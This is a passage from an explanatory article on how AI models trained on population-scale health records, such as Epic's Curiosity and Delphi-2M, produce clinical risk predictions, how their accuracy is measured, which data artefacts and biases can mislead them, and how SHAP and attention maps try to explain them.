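# Explaining and verifying clinical conclusions that AI draws from population-scale medical records

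## How does an AI reach a conclusion about a patient from millions of records?

An electronic health record is the digital file that hospitals and clinics keep of a patient's diagnoses, test results, drugs, visits and clinicians' notes. Health systems keep these records to run care and bill for it, and researchers now also use them in bulk to train AI. A health-record model is an AI model trained on the records of very many patients to predict events in a new patient's record. Its output may be a two-year risk of heart failure, the chance of another hospital stay within 30 days, or a ranked list of likely diagnoses. A clinical conclusion is a statement of this kind about one patient that could change that patient's care. Clinical decision support is software that shows the conclusion to a clinician, who then decides what to do.

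Doctors have used risk scores for decades. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease combines a handful of facts, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, using fixed published weights, so anyone with a calculator can reproduce the result. AI models trained on health records take in a patient's long coded history, cover hundreds or thousands of conditions at once, and contain millions or billions of numerical weights that no person chose. Many of their predictions are good, but usually no one can tell a clinician why a patient got a particular number. Hospitals and regulators must therefore work out how to explain such a conclusion, or how to check it without an explanation.

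Curiosity, originally called Comet, is a large model from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software. How it was built is public in some detail.

### From chart to tokens

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025) uses data from Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. The researchers kept only adults who had at least two successive face-to-face visits within two years, because people who get most of their care elsewhere have incomplete records. That left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events between January 2012 and April 2025.

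A model of this type works on sequences of symbols from a fixed list, so every event has to be converted into one or more of these symbols, called tokens. Medicine already had codes that could be used for this, such as C25 for pancreatic cancer in the international classification of diseases. In the standard drug classification, low-dose aspirin is B01AC06, which Curiosity receives as three tokens (B01, AC, 06) running from the broad drug group down to the substance. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of the distribution that the value falls in. Each visit starts with a start token, the department and any complaint, and ends with an end token. Gaps in time also have tokens, from "1-5 minutes" up to six months, and longer gaps repeat the six-month token.

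A 58-year-old man might see his family doctor about stomach pain, have a blood sugar test and leave with a prescription for aspirin. His record of the visit might become this sequence of tokens: male; age 55 to 59; office visit starts; family medicine; abdominal pain; HbA1c; top tenth; B01; AC; 06; office visit ends; three to six months. The first Curiosity had a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens to cover all patients and events.

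The coding also limits the information a conclusion can rest on. Waxler and colleagues gave the model no clinical notes, images, vital signs or allergies, so what a doctor saw or wrote in prose counted only if it also produced a code. Sorting laboratory values into tenths loses information too, because a mildly raised value and a critically raised one could become the same token, as Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, their paper on the second version of the model. For that version, they replaced the tenths with 30 bands that are finer at the extremes, added blood pressure, weight, births and deaths, and roughly doubled the vocabulary to 14,704 tokens.

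### Learning to predict the next event

Curiosity is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It converts each token into a list of numbers. Then, layer by layer, it updates each list with a weighted mixture of the lists for earlier tokens (the mechanism goes by the name of attention), until the list at the end of the sequence carries information from the whole history. From that last list the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

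p(next token is y) = exp(z_y) / sum of exp(z_v) over all tokens v

During training, the model predicts the next token in real records, and each prediction is compared with the token that followed. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If p is 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if p is 0.01, it is 4.6. After each batch of records, an algorithm shifts all the weights, or parameters, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The largest model in the first series has 1 billion parameters and processed 1.7 trillion tokens, or about a dozen passes through the training records.

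Waxler and colleagues borrowed the network's design from a language model, Qwen2, but started from random weights, so Curiosity contains no knowledge from textbooks or guidelines. If codes for tobacco dependence tend to come before codes for lung cancer, training will adjust the weights to make lung cancer codes more likely after tobacco codes, because this lowers the penalty. *Medical world models* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that "the recorded future is not purely biological," so training will also pick up anything else that helps to predict codes, including the habits of doctors and billing departments.

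The first version could handle only 8,192 tokens of a patient's history at a time, and many patients have more. When a history is too long, the software removes the oldest tokens, which include early illnesses and the sex and age tokens at the start of the sequence. Nagarathnam and colleagues doubled the window to 16,384 tokens, partly because their richer coding uses more tokens per patient.

### From simulated timelines to a probability

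The next event in a patient's record is often routine, such as a blood count or the passing of two weeks, but the clinician wants to know the chance of a disease, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) within two years. To estimate that risk, Curiosity simulates what might happen to the patient. It draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the history, and predicts again from the longer history. It repeats these steps until it has produced one possible future, called a simulated timeline. Then it returns to the real history and generates another.

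For new diseases, Waxler and colleagues generated 60 timelines per patient, initially of up to 2,000 tokens each, with up to two further attempts to extend those that stopped short of two years. The probability is a matter of counting:

P(disease within the horizon) = timelines in which the disease appears in time / timelines in which it appears in time or that run to the end of the horizon

Suppose 4 of the 60 timelines run out of tokens before two years without any sign of COPD, so they drop out of the count. If 7 of the remaining 56 include COPD, the patient's two-year risk is 7/56, or 12.5%.

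The same batch of timelines can answer other questions, about heart failure or the number of emergency visits, without further training. But the estimates can be too high, because the counting rule keeps an unfinished timeline if the disease has already appeared and discards it if not. Patients with the densest records are most exposed to this bias. Estimates also vary somewhat from one batch to the next. With 60 timelines, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Each of the six new diseases in the test occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients, so an ordinary patient's estimate is either zero or higher than the average risk. Waxler and colleagues found that predictions of new disease were particularly sensitive to the number of timelines.

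### A rate for every disease

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, present Delphi-2M, a model that computes a probability more directly. It has 2.2 million parameters; Curiosity has more than 400 times as many. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of volunteers. Its input is a list of diagnoses, each with the age at which it first appeared, plus sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use.

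For each of more than 1,000 diseases, and for death, Delphi-2M outputs a rate per day, λ = exp(z), where z is again the network's score. One can picture a separate alarm clock for every disease, each set to go off at a random moment, with a higher rate meaning an earlier alarm on average. The chance that disease j comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the same formula that Curiosity uses for its next token. But the rates also carry the timing. The chance that an event occurs within a year is

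P(within one year) = 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ)

A rate of 0.0001 per day, for example, gives a 3.6% chance over a year. The formula treats the rate as constant, which is reasonable only over short periods. Shmatko and colleagues therefore added artificial "no event" tokens at random to each person's record, one every five years on average, to keep the intervals between predictions short.

Reading a risk from a rate involves no random draws, so the same history always gives the same answer. Delphi-2M can also generate whole futures, but these do not reliably predict what will happen to an individual. Starting from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for a guess from age and sex alone. Shmatko and colleagues stress that chance plays a large part and that a prediction is compatible with a range of outcomes for the same person.

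### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers most often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. Curiosity's first version scored 0.921 for new dementia within two years, among people aged 60 or over, and 0.801 for a first heart attack. The main advantage of these models is that they predict many outcomes, but a model or test for a single outcome can predict it better. Waxler and colleagues trained conventional models for the same dementia and heart attack tasks, and the best scored 0.933 and 0.852. For diabetes, Delphi-2M did worse than one blood test, HbA1c.

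The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If a model's predicted probabilities were accurate and all of them were halved, its AUROC would stay the same, though every risk would be half what it should be. The change would worsen the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Waxler and colleagues found good calibration for the number of visits a patient would make in the next year, but Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that good results on past records do not by themselves establish that the simulated estimates are calibrated risks for individuals.

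Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can be calculated once somebody picks a threshold above which the software flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the illness, which is what a clinician looking at a flag wants to know. It depends heavily on how common the illness is.

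Take 10,000 patients of whom 1% are ill, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged patients, 80 are ill, a positive predictive value of 14%. The model flags 80% of ill patients and only 5% of healthy ones, but there are 99 healthy patients for every ill one, so it flags about six healthy patients for every ill one. If 10% of all patients were ill, 64% of the patients flagged by the same model would be ill. If 0.3% were ill, less than 5% of the flagged patients would be.

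The last figure is realistic, since new alcohol use disorder occurred in 0.3% of the population on which Waxler and colleagues tested Curiosity. Their dementia result shows the same effect in real data. Besides the AUROC of 0.921, they report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.152. This measure is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds. Only 0.6% of the cohort developed dementia, so 0.152 is about 25 times better than picking people at random, but at a typical threshold most of the flagged patients would still not get the diagnosis within the two years.

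### When a forecast counts as a diagnosis

Strictly speaking, these models predict codes in a patient's record. In Waxler and colleagues' test, a patient counted as having developed COPD if a COPD code appeared at two outpatient visits, or at a single emergency, urgent-care or inpatient visit. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that the patient has the disease now, based on evidence such as a scan or a biopsy. A forecast that a code will appear in three years is a prognosis rather than a diagnosis.

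Predicting a disease is close to diagnosing it when the horizon is short and the disease is slow. A patient whose record will show pancreatic cancer next month almost certainly has the tumour today, so a high one-month risk means the cancer is probably already there. To test Curiosity's use in diagnosis, Epic's developers selected patients who eventually received one of nine diagnoses of the liver, bile ducts, gallbladder or pancreas, or one of nine rheumatic diagnoses. From several points in the year before the diagnosis, they had Curiosity generate 40 timelines and estimate the risk of every disease in the group over the following 18 months. They counted a risk of 10% or more as a flag.

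For all nine sets of patients in the liver and pancreas group, Curiosity flagged the correct disease more often than any other. At the start of the visit when the diagnosis first appeared, the AUROC was 0.818 for pancreatic cancer but 0.594 for acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly and leaves little trace beforehand. The rheumatic results were weaker. Curiosity flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whatever disease they turned out to have, and among the other eight diseases it never flagged the correct one most often.

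Everyone in the evaluation had one of the diseases, so it cannot show how many people without any of them would have been flagged. The results therefore should not be read as the performance of a diagnostic test. Waxler and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell whether an early flag came before doctors suspected the disease or reflected an investigation already under way. In practice, a prediction becomes a clinical conclusion when someone sets the disease definition, time horizon and threshold and shows the result to a clinician, and it becomes a diagnosis only if the clinician confirms it.

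### Where the models stand

These models are not yet part of routine care. A 2026 review by Guo and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* found no descriptions of their deployment in clinical settings. Curiosity seems closest to deployment. Researchers at organisations that contribute to Cosmos have had access to it since February 2026. At its annual meeting in August, Epic announced that 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate the model and that it planned to release the model in its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic has also promised that the model will be evaluated separately for each workflow before daily use.

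The second version, which Nagarathnam and colleagues described in November 2026, has 4.3 billion parameters. Its training data cover 172 million patients and include children for the first time. It can also predict recorded deaths, with an AUROC of 0.942 for death within 30 days of a hospital admission. It matches or beats the first version on most tasks that both can do. Yet the researchers, most of whom work at Epic, write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible", and they list prospective studies, local calibration and checks in clinically important subgroups among the work still needed. Release is planned for four months after the paper. The gaps may close by then for a few well-chosen uses, but it is hard to see how they could close for everything the model can predict.

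Other groups are at earlier stages. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo, a model trained and tested on 25 billion records from 7.2 million patients of a US hospital system. Apollo takes in images and clinical text as well as codes, and compresses a patient's history into a list of numbers. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on modelling intensive-care patients, explains that developers probe or fine-tune models of this type for each question and do not simulate futures with them. Zhang and colleagues evaluated Apollo on 322 prediction and search tasks, using 1.4 million patients held out for testing. ReClaim, also from 2026, learns from insurance claims.

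England's Foresight had the widest national coverage, with de-identified data from 57 million people. NHS England paused it in June 2025 after family doctors' representatives objected that they had not known data collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train it (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The dispute was about permission to use the records, not the accuracy of the predictions.

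### Why the basis of one output cannot be read off

People call these models black boxes for two reasons, which have different remedies. One is secrecy. Under the access rules in Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people affiliated with a participating organisation and approved by it can work directly with the data, and nobody can buy access. An outside scientist who doubts a result therefore cannot retrain the model on the same records to check it. There are decent reasons to restrict access to patients' files, but a hospital can negotiate for access or a regulator can demand it.

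The other reason is complexity, which would remain even if Epic published everything. The 12.5% risk of COPD for the patient discussed earlier comes from 60 timelines of up to 2,000 tokens each, or up to 120,000 random draws before any retries. For each draw, the network used its billion parameters to compute probabilities from the preceding history. No single parameter represents smoking or cough, and the same parameters produce the COPD estimate, the cholesterol forecasts and the lengths of hospital stays. A simple risk score adds a fixed number of points for each factor, so one can see how much smoking contributed, but in a transformer the effect of a smoking code can depend on every other token in the history and on their order.

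The output also has no written rule or identifiable source patients behind it that a doctor could look up. Each training record shifted the model's weights by a minute amount, and the finished model doesn't store how each one shifted them. Curiosity gives a probability without a list of similar cases. Epic's separate "look-alike" tool compares a patient with similar cases in Cosmos, so a clinician using it can at least ask who those cases were.

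Waxler and colleagues claim that their method is interpretable in one sense, because clinicians can read the individual timelines. This is partly right. A clinician can judge whether a timeline in which repeated chest infections lead to a COPD diagnosis is plausible, which a bare 12.5% does not allow, and an absurd timeline would be a warning. But a timeline shows only what the model generates after the patient's history, not which entries in that history made such futures common, which is what a clinician means by asking what the conclusion is based on.

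Curiosity's first version did worse than conventional models built for the purpose on all eight outcomes that its developers, Waxler and colleagues, tested in patients treated for high cholesterol. They write that the factors behind the shortfall "remain unclear", even though they had the weights, the code and the training data.

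## Why does it matter what the conclusion rests on?

A good score can be as hard to explain as Curiosity's shortfall on high-cholesterol patients, and the reason for a good score matters more because hospitals act on models that score well. A model raises its AUROC by using any pattern that separates patients who get the outcome from patients who don't. Many of these patterns come from the disease, but others are recording artefacts, which reflect how care was recorded or delivered. Some artefacts disappear when a model moves to another hospital, which makes its predictions worse. Others still predict well but would mislead anyone who used them to choose a treatment.

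### Missing records that look like good health

Delphi-2M, the model that outputs a daily rate for every disease, was trained on data from UK Biobank. The Biobank compiled its volunteers' diagnoses from their own reports, family doctors' files, hospital admissions, and the cancer and death registries. Not every source was available for every person and period. If a volunteer's hospital data are missing, the record will show none of the diseases that only hospitals diagnose, even if the person had them.

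Hospitals make 93% of diagnoses of septicaemia, a life-threatening infection of the blood. Shmatko and colleagues found that the rate Delphi-2M predicts for it is eight times higher for people with any other hospital record than for people with none. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate is ten times higher on average. Part of this difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But a hospital record also shows that the Biobank holds that person's hospital data, so a later case of septicaemia would be recorded. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data. They also calculated attributions, scores for how much each item in a record raised or lowered a prediction, and found that diseases had more influence on predictions of other diseases from the same source.

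The average accuracy score did not reveal this, because the volunteers held back for testing had the same gaps in their records and the shortcut worked for them too. The predicted rates also closely matched the observed number of cases, because both count only recorded diagnoses. A test in Denmark revealed little more. Shmatko and colleagues ran the model unchanged on 1.93 million Danes, whose diagnoses all come from national hospital registers, so knowing that hospital data exist gives no advantage. The average AUROC was 0.67, against 0.69 in the comparable UK test. This drop of 0.02 was not enough to show that the septicaemia estimates depended on which files the Biobank had obtained, especially since the Danish data also lacked smoking, alcohol and body mass, which might explain the drop. The researchers found the fault by comparing predictions for people with and without each source of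 records.

This fault mainly harms prediction. A patient who has just moved from another region could get a reassuring estimate because their old hospital records are missing. If a clinician then watches the patient less closely, treatment suffers too.

A second gap in the same data is that it includes no deaths before recruitment, because the Biobank recruited only living people, mostly aged 40 to 70. Recorded mortality is therefore zero until recruitment and then jumps. Shmatko and colleagues warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated facts that staff recorded at recruitment.

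Even the amount of data in a record can indicate how sick a patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many. A researcher who includes only well-documented patients therefore includes too many sick ones. Curiosity's training data exclude people without two face-to-face visits within two years, so the model learned little from people who seldom see a doctor, and its estimates for them deserve less confidence.

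### Predictions that follow the doctor's suspicion

Doctors order tests because something worries them, and the order stays in the record whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well such orders predict whether a patient will be alive three years later, using all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 whom two Boston hospitals saw in one year. For each laboratory test, they compared simple models that started from age, sex and race. One model added the test result, and another added only the timing, which meant the hour and day of the order and the interval since the same test was last done. The result or the timing improved predictions for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than the result.

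The white blood cell count, a routine test for infection, shows how this happens. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless a patient is seriously ill, so the hour is a better sign of the patient's condition than the normal result is. The difference was even larger for repeat tests. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 97.4% among those with a low count at least a year after theirs.

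Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time, so their results do not show how much a model with a patient's whole history depends on timing. But such a model does receive information about timing. Curiosity's input, for example, includes the gaps between events, as well as the type of visit and the department. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports that its prediction model had partial access to the pattern of what doctors had chosen to measure, even though the researchers estimated the missing laboratory values before training it.

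This is a serious problem for a model that is supposed to help with diagnosis, as Curiosity's differential diagnosis test illustrates. A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Waxler and colleagues ran the test, described earlier, on 18 liver, pancreas and rheumatic diseases, with 466 to 1,256 patients for each. Each patient had the diagnosis code at two or more separate visits, because a single code may only mean that a doctor was ruling the disease out. For its predictions, Curiosity used up to nine randomly chosen visits from the preceding year and the start of the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. It received nothing from later in that visit, so its predictions could not draw on the tests and notes that established the diagnosis that day.

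For most of the 18 diseases, Curiosity had flagged more than half of the patients for the correct disease by the last prediction, and more than a quarter of them weeks earlier. It did best on slow diseases of the liver, with a final AUROC of 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease and 0.833 for chronic viral hepatitis. For the rheumatic diseases, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. In the eight rheumatic groups other than osteoarthritis, the correct disease ranked second in five, third in two and fourth in one. Conventional models did much worse, many with AUROCs close to 0.5, but they had been trained to pick out patients with one disease from a broad mix of patients, not to tell similar diseases apart.

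These are impressive results for a model nobody trained specifically for diagnosis. But, as Waxler and colleagues acknowledge, an early flag may only reflect a workup (the series of tests that leads to a diagnosis) already under way. Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about weight loss and jaundice. The doctor orders liver tests, sends her for an abdominal scan and refers her to a gastroenterologist. The tests, the billed scan and the specialist's department all become tokens. If Curiosity now flags pancreatic cancer three weeks before the diagnosis code appears, the flag is correct and early, but the doctor ordered the scan because the doctor already suspected a tumour. Leaving out the final visit does not solve this, because the workup may have begun months before. Waxler and colleagues chose these diseases partly because diagnosing them can take several visits.

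The AUROC generally rose as the diagnosis approached. This could be because the disease had left more traces in the record or because doctors were already beginning to suspect it. An average accuracy score can't distinguish between these explanations, and the score will be higher the more the record reflects the doctors' thinking. Researchers can distinguish between them by testing predictions on the record as it stood before anyone acted on a suspicion, as later evaluations of Epic's older sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, tried to do.

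Predictions based on signs of a doctor's suspicion, such as scans and referrals, can be accurate, and they do no harm when used to plan beds or clinics. But a doctor treating a patient may learn nothing new from them. If nobody has taken the patient's symptoms seriously, the record contains no scan or referral, and the model may well give a low risk. That result would seem to justify dismissing the symptoms of the patient who most needed a second opinion. Such a model can worsen decisions about whom to investigate even though its predictions are accurate on average.

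### When treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a conventional method that gives each factor a single weight. Another system was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

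Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, when such patients had survived because they were admitted.

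The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they had found it only because another system happened to be readable, and they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that weight by hand.

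Their caution looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a newer type of model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, so a person can inspect every part. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients did better because, like the patients with asthma, they received earlier and more aggressive care.

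This kind of fault can raise a model's average accuracy score. The asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk was right. If a developer changed the asthma weight to reflect the real danger, the AUROC would probably fall slightly, and someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the correction had made the model worse.

### Why a good prediction may not say what to do

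The pneumonia models answered a different question from the one the hospitals were asking. The records contain the answer to this one:

P(death | asthma, usual care)

To decide whether a patient can safely go home, a doctor needs this instead:

P(death | asthma, do(send home))

In the study of causation, "do" means that somebody sets the treatment, regardless of what doctors would otherwise have chosen for that patient.

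Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die. A perfectly calibrated model gives the asthma patients a risk of 5% and the others a risk of 11%. If a hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 8%, all the asthma patients go home and four times as many of them die. The 5% prediction was correct when the hospital acted on it, but it becomes wrong once these patients stop getting intensive care.

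More data of the same kind would not help. If doctors send almost every asthma patient to intensive care, the records of ten million such patients will still include hardly anyone whose outcome shows what happens at home. Kusner and Loftus (2020) note more generally in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so the data alone usually cannot identify the right one. Researchers also need experiments, expert knowledge or defensible assumptions.

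Adding a drug to a patient's history and simulating new timelines doesn't necessarily show the drug's effect. Suppose someone adds the token for metformin, a diabetes drug, and has Curiosity generate new timelines. In the training records, metformin mostly follows a doctor's judgement that a patient has diabetes, so the new timelines reflect the usual prospects of people with diabetes and might be worse even if the drug helps. A model could in principle adjust for this if the record held everything the doctor had considered, but Curiosity's first version had neither clinical notes nor vital signs. Waxler and colleagues list "what if" questions of this kind, with metformin as their example, as future work. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the dependencies in Delphi-2M as causes that someone could use to change a patient's future health.

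The difficulty remains even when a model is readable. Caruana and colleagues emphasise that their model is not causal, although people can inspect every curve in it, and that human experts have to work out the causes behind the patterns. The asthma curve shows only that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and someone had to know how the hospitals treated asthma to see why.

Many uses of a prediction need no causal knowledge. A hospital can use the number of blood tests taken at 4 am to predict how many beds it will need next week. As Agniel and colleagues remark, no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. Similarly, a high predicted risk of pancreatic cancer can lead to a scan, and doctors can then base treatment on what the scan shows. The danger arises when someone withdraws care because the predicted risk is low, or tries to correct something because it raised the predicted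 risk.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The models in the pneumonia project predicted the outcome that mattered. Sometimes developers have no direct measure of the outcome they care about, so they train a model on a substitute. For example, many US health systems run programmes that offer extra care to patients with complex needs, but places are limited. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that the tools that select patients often predict future medical spending and treat it as a measure of need.

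Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used tool that scored patients' health risk by predicting the cost of their care. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients the tool classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the tool therefore predicted lower costs for them. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

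The score was a sound forecast of spending. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that its cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. Measuring accuracy separately for each group often exposes unfair models, but here it would have missed the fault, as would measuring average accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of whether it was a valid measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the same patients. Few outsiders could have done so, since companies rarely let independent researchers examine the algorithms they sell.

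The poor substitute led the tool to underestimate how much help Black patients needed, and health systems relied on its scores to decide who got that help. Unlike the asthma problem, this one could be fixed fairly directly by predicting a better measure of illness.

Health-record models have a milder form of the problem built in, because they predict diagnosis codes, which are stand-ins for diseases. A code appears in the record only if the patient sees a doctor who makes the diagnosis and enters it. Financial incentives can change how often that happens. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which depression diagnoses rose sharply when clinics had a financial reason to look for the condition. Codes can also miss cases. Waxler and colleagues, who trained Curiosity on a dataset called Cosmos, mention an earlier study of Cosmos that found fewer lupus patients than expected when it relied on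 diagnosis codes. If a woman has lupus that no doctor has recognised, she is treated as free of the disease in both the training data and the test data, so a model that wrongly gives her a low risk is scored as correct.

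## What can explanation methods recover from a health-record model?

People found the asthma fault because they could read the rules of one of the pneumonia systems. Nobody can read the parameters of Curiosity or Delphi-2M in that way, so researchers run a separate method on the finished model to produce a post hoc explanation of what drove an output. The explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the output. A doctor might find every item in an explanation medically sensible even if those items had little to do with the prediction.

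### Dividing a prediction among the entries in a record

The most common post hoc explanation is a set of attributions, one score for each entry in the record. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates them with a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who cooperated. Here the players are the entries, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. With n entries, the share of entry i is

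φ_i = sum over all sets S of other entries of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the model's prediction when the record contains only the entries in S, and |S| is the number of entries in S. In words, one adds the entries to an empty record in every possible order, notes how much the prediction changes when entry i goes in, and takes the average.

Suppose a model gives a baseline risk of pancreatic cancer of 1%. Weight loss alone makes it 2%, newly diagnosed diabetes alone makes it 3%, and both together make it 8%. With two entries there are only two orders, so the shares are

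weight loss: ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (8 − 3) = 3 points

diabetes: ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (8 − 2) = 4 points

The shares add up to the 7 points between 1% and 8%, as Shapley values always do. But separately the two findings add only 1 and 2 points. The other 4 points arise only when both are present, and the rule splits them equally. A model that reasons quite differently can produce the same explanation:

| | Neither | Weight loss only | Diabetes only | Both | Shapley shares |
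|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 3 and 4 points |
| Model B | 1% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 3 and 4 points |

If the diabetes diagnosis turns out to be based on a laboratory error, a clinician who subtracts its 4 percentage points from 8% will expect a risk of 4%. Model B would give that risk, but model A would give 2%. Extensions of the method also score pairs of entries, but a record with 50 entries has 1,225 pairs, and few clinicians would read that many scores.

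A record with 50 entries has about a thousand trillion subsets. SHAP can calculate each entry's share of the prediction exactly and efficiently for models built from decision trees, but for a transformer it has to estimate the shares from a sample of subsets. Curiosity would have to simulate a separate batch of timelines for each subset.

Medical records cause a further difficulty because they can record the same condition in several ways. Diabetes may appear as a diagnosis code, a high HbA1c result and a prescription for metformin. If the model can infer the disease from any of them, the three entries share the credit, and each can look less important than a finding that was recorded once. Some of the subsets also describe very rare patients, such as people who take metformin and have no sign of diabetes. The model's predictions for them are poorly grounded but still count towards the average.

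Shmatko and colleagues applied SHAP to Delphi-2M and gave the example of a UK Biobank volunteer diagnosed with pancreatic cancer at 68. Immediately before the diagnosis, the model's estimate of this person's risk was 19 times higher than it would otherwise have been, and SHAP attributed the increase to a series of earlier diagnoses of digestive tract conditions. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

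This is more useful than a bare number because a doctor can see that the estimate rests on digestive disease rather than, say, smoking, and can look up those diagnoses. However, a 19-fold increase is relative. If the starting risk were 1 in 2,000 a year, the raised risk would still be just under 1%. The attribution also doesn't explain why digestive diagnoses precede the cancer in the data. The scores would be the same whether those diagnoses were conditions that lead to cancer, early symptoms of an undiscovered tumour, or labels that doctors used while looking for one.

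The wider results give some reason not to read the scores as causes. When Shmatko and colleagues averaged SHAP values over 100,639 people, the influence of one disease on another was often about as large as the influence in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the model's representation of diseases, which places those that occur close together in time near each other.

### Attention maps

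A transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts, whenever it makes a prediction. Software can extract them without extra computation and display them as a map over the patient's history. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M's weights on cancer stay high for long periods after the diagnosis, while those on septicaemia and heart attacks soon fade. This fits their SHAP results, in which cancer's effect on predicted mortality takes several years to halve, while septicaemia's drops sharply. A conventional survival analysis of the data showed the same pattern.

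*A multi-domain EHR foundation model for predicting Hepatitis B liver disease* uses attention maps in case studies of individual patients. The attention patterns resembled the "one-liners" that clinical staff use to sum up a patient.

An attention map has serious gaps as an explanation of one prediction. The weight on a token doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the risk, so a heavily weighted scan result may have lowered it. Above the first layer, the list of numbers at each position already contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on the token that ends an office visit may reflect anything that happened during the visit. Delphi-2M has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights in each, so each prediction has 144 maps, and someone has to decide which to show.

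### Copies that are easier to explain

Another approach is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and then explain the surrogate. This requires only the original's inputs and outputs, so it could suit an outsider who cannot obtain the weights.

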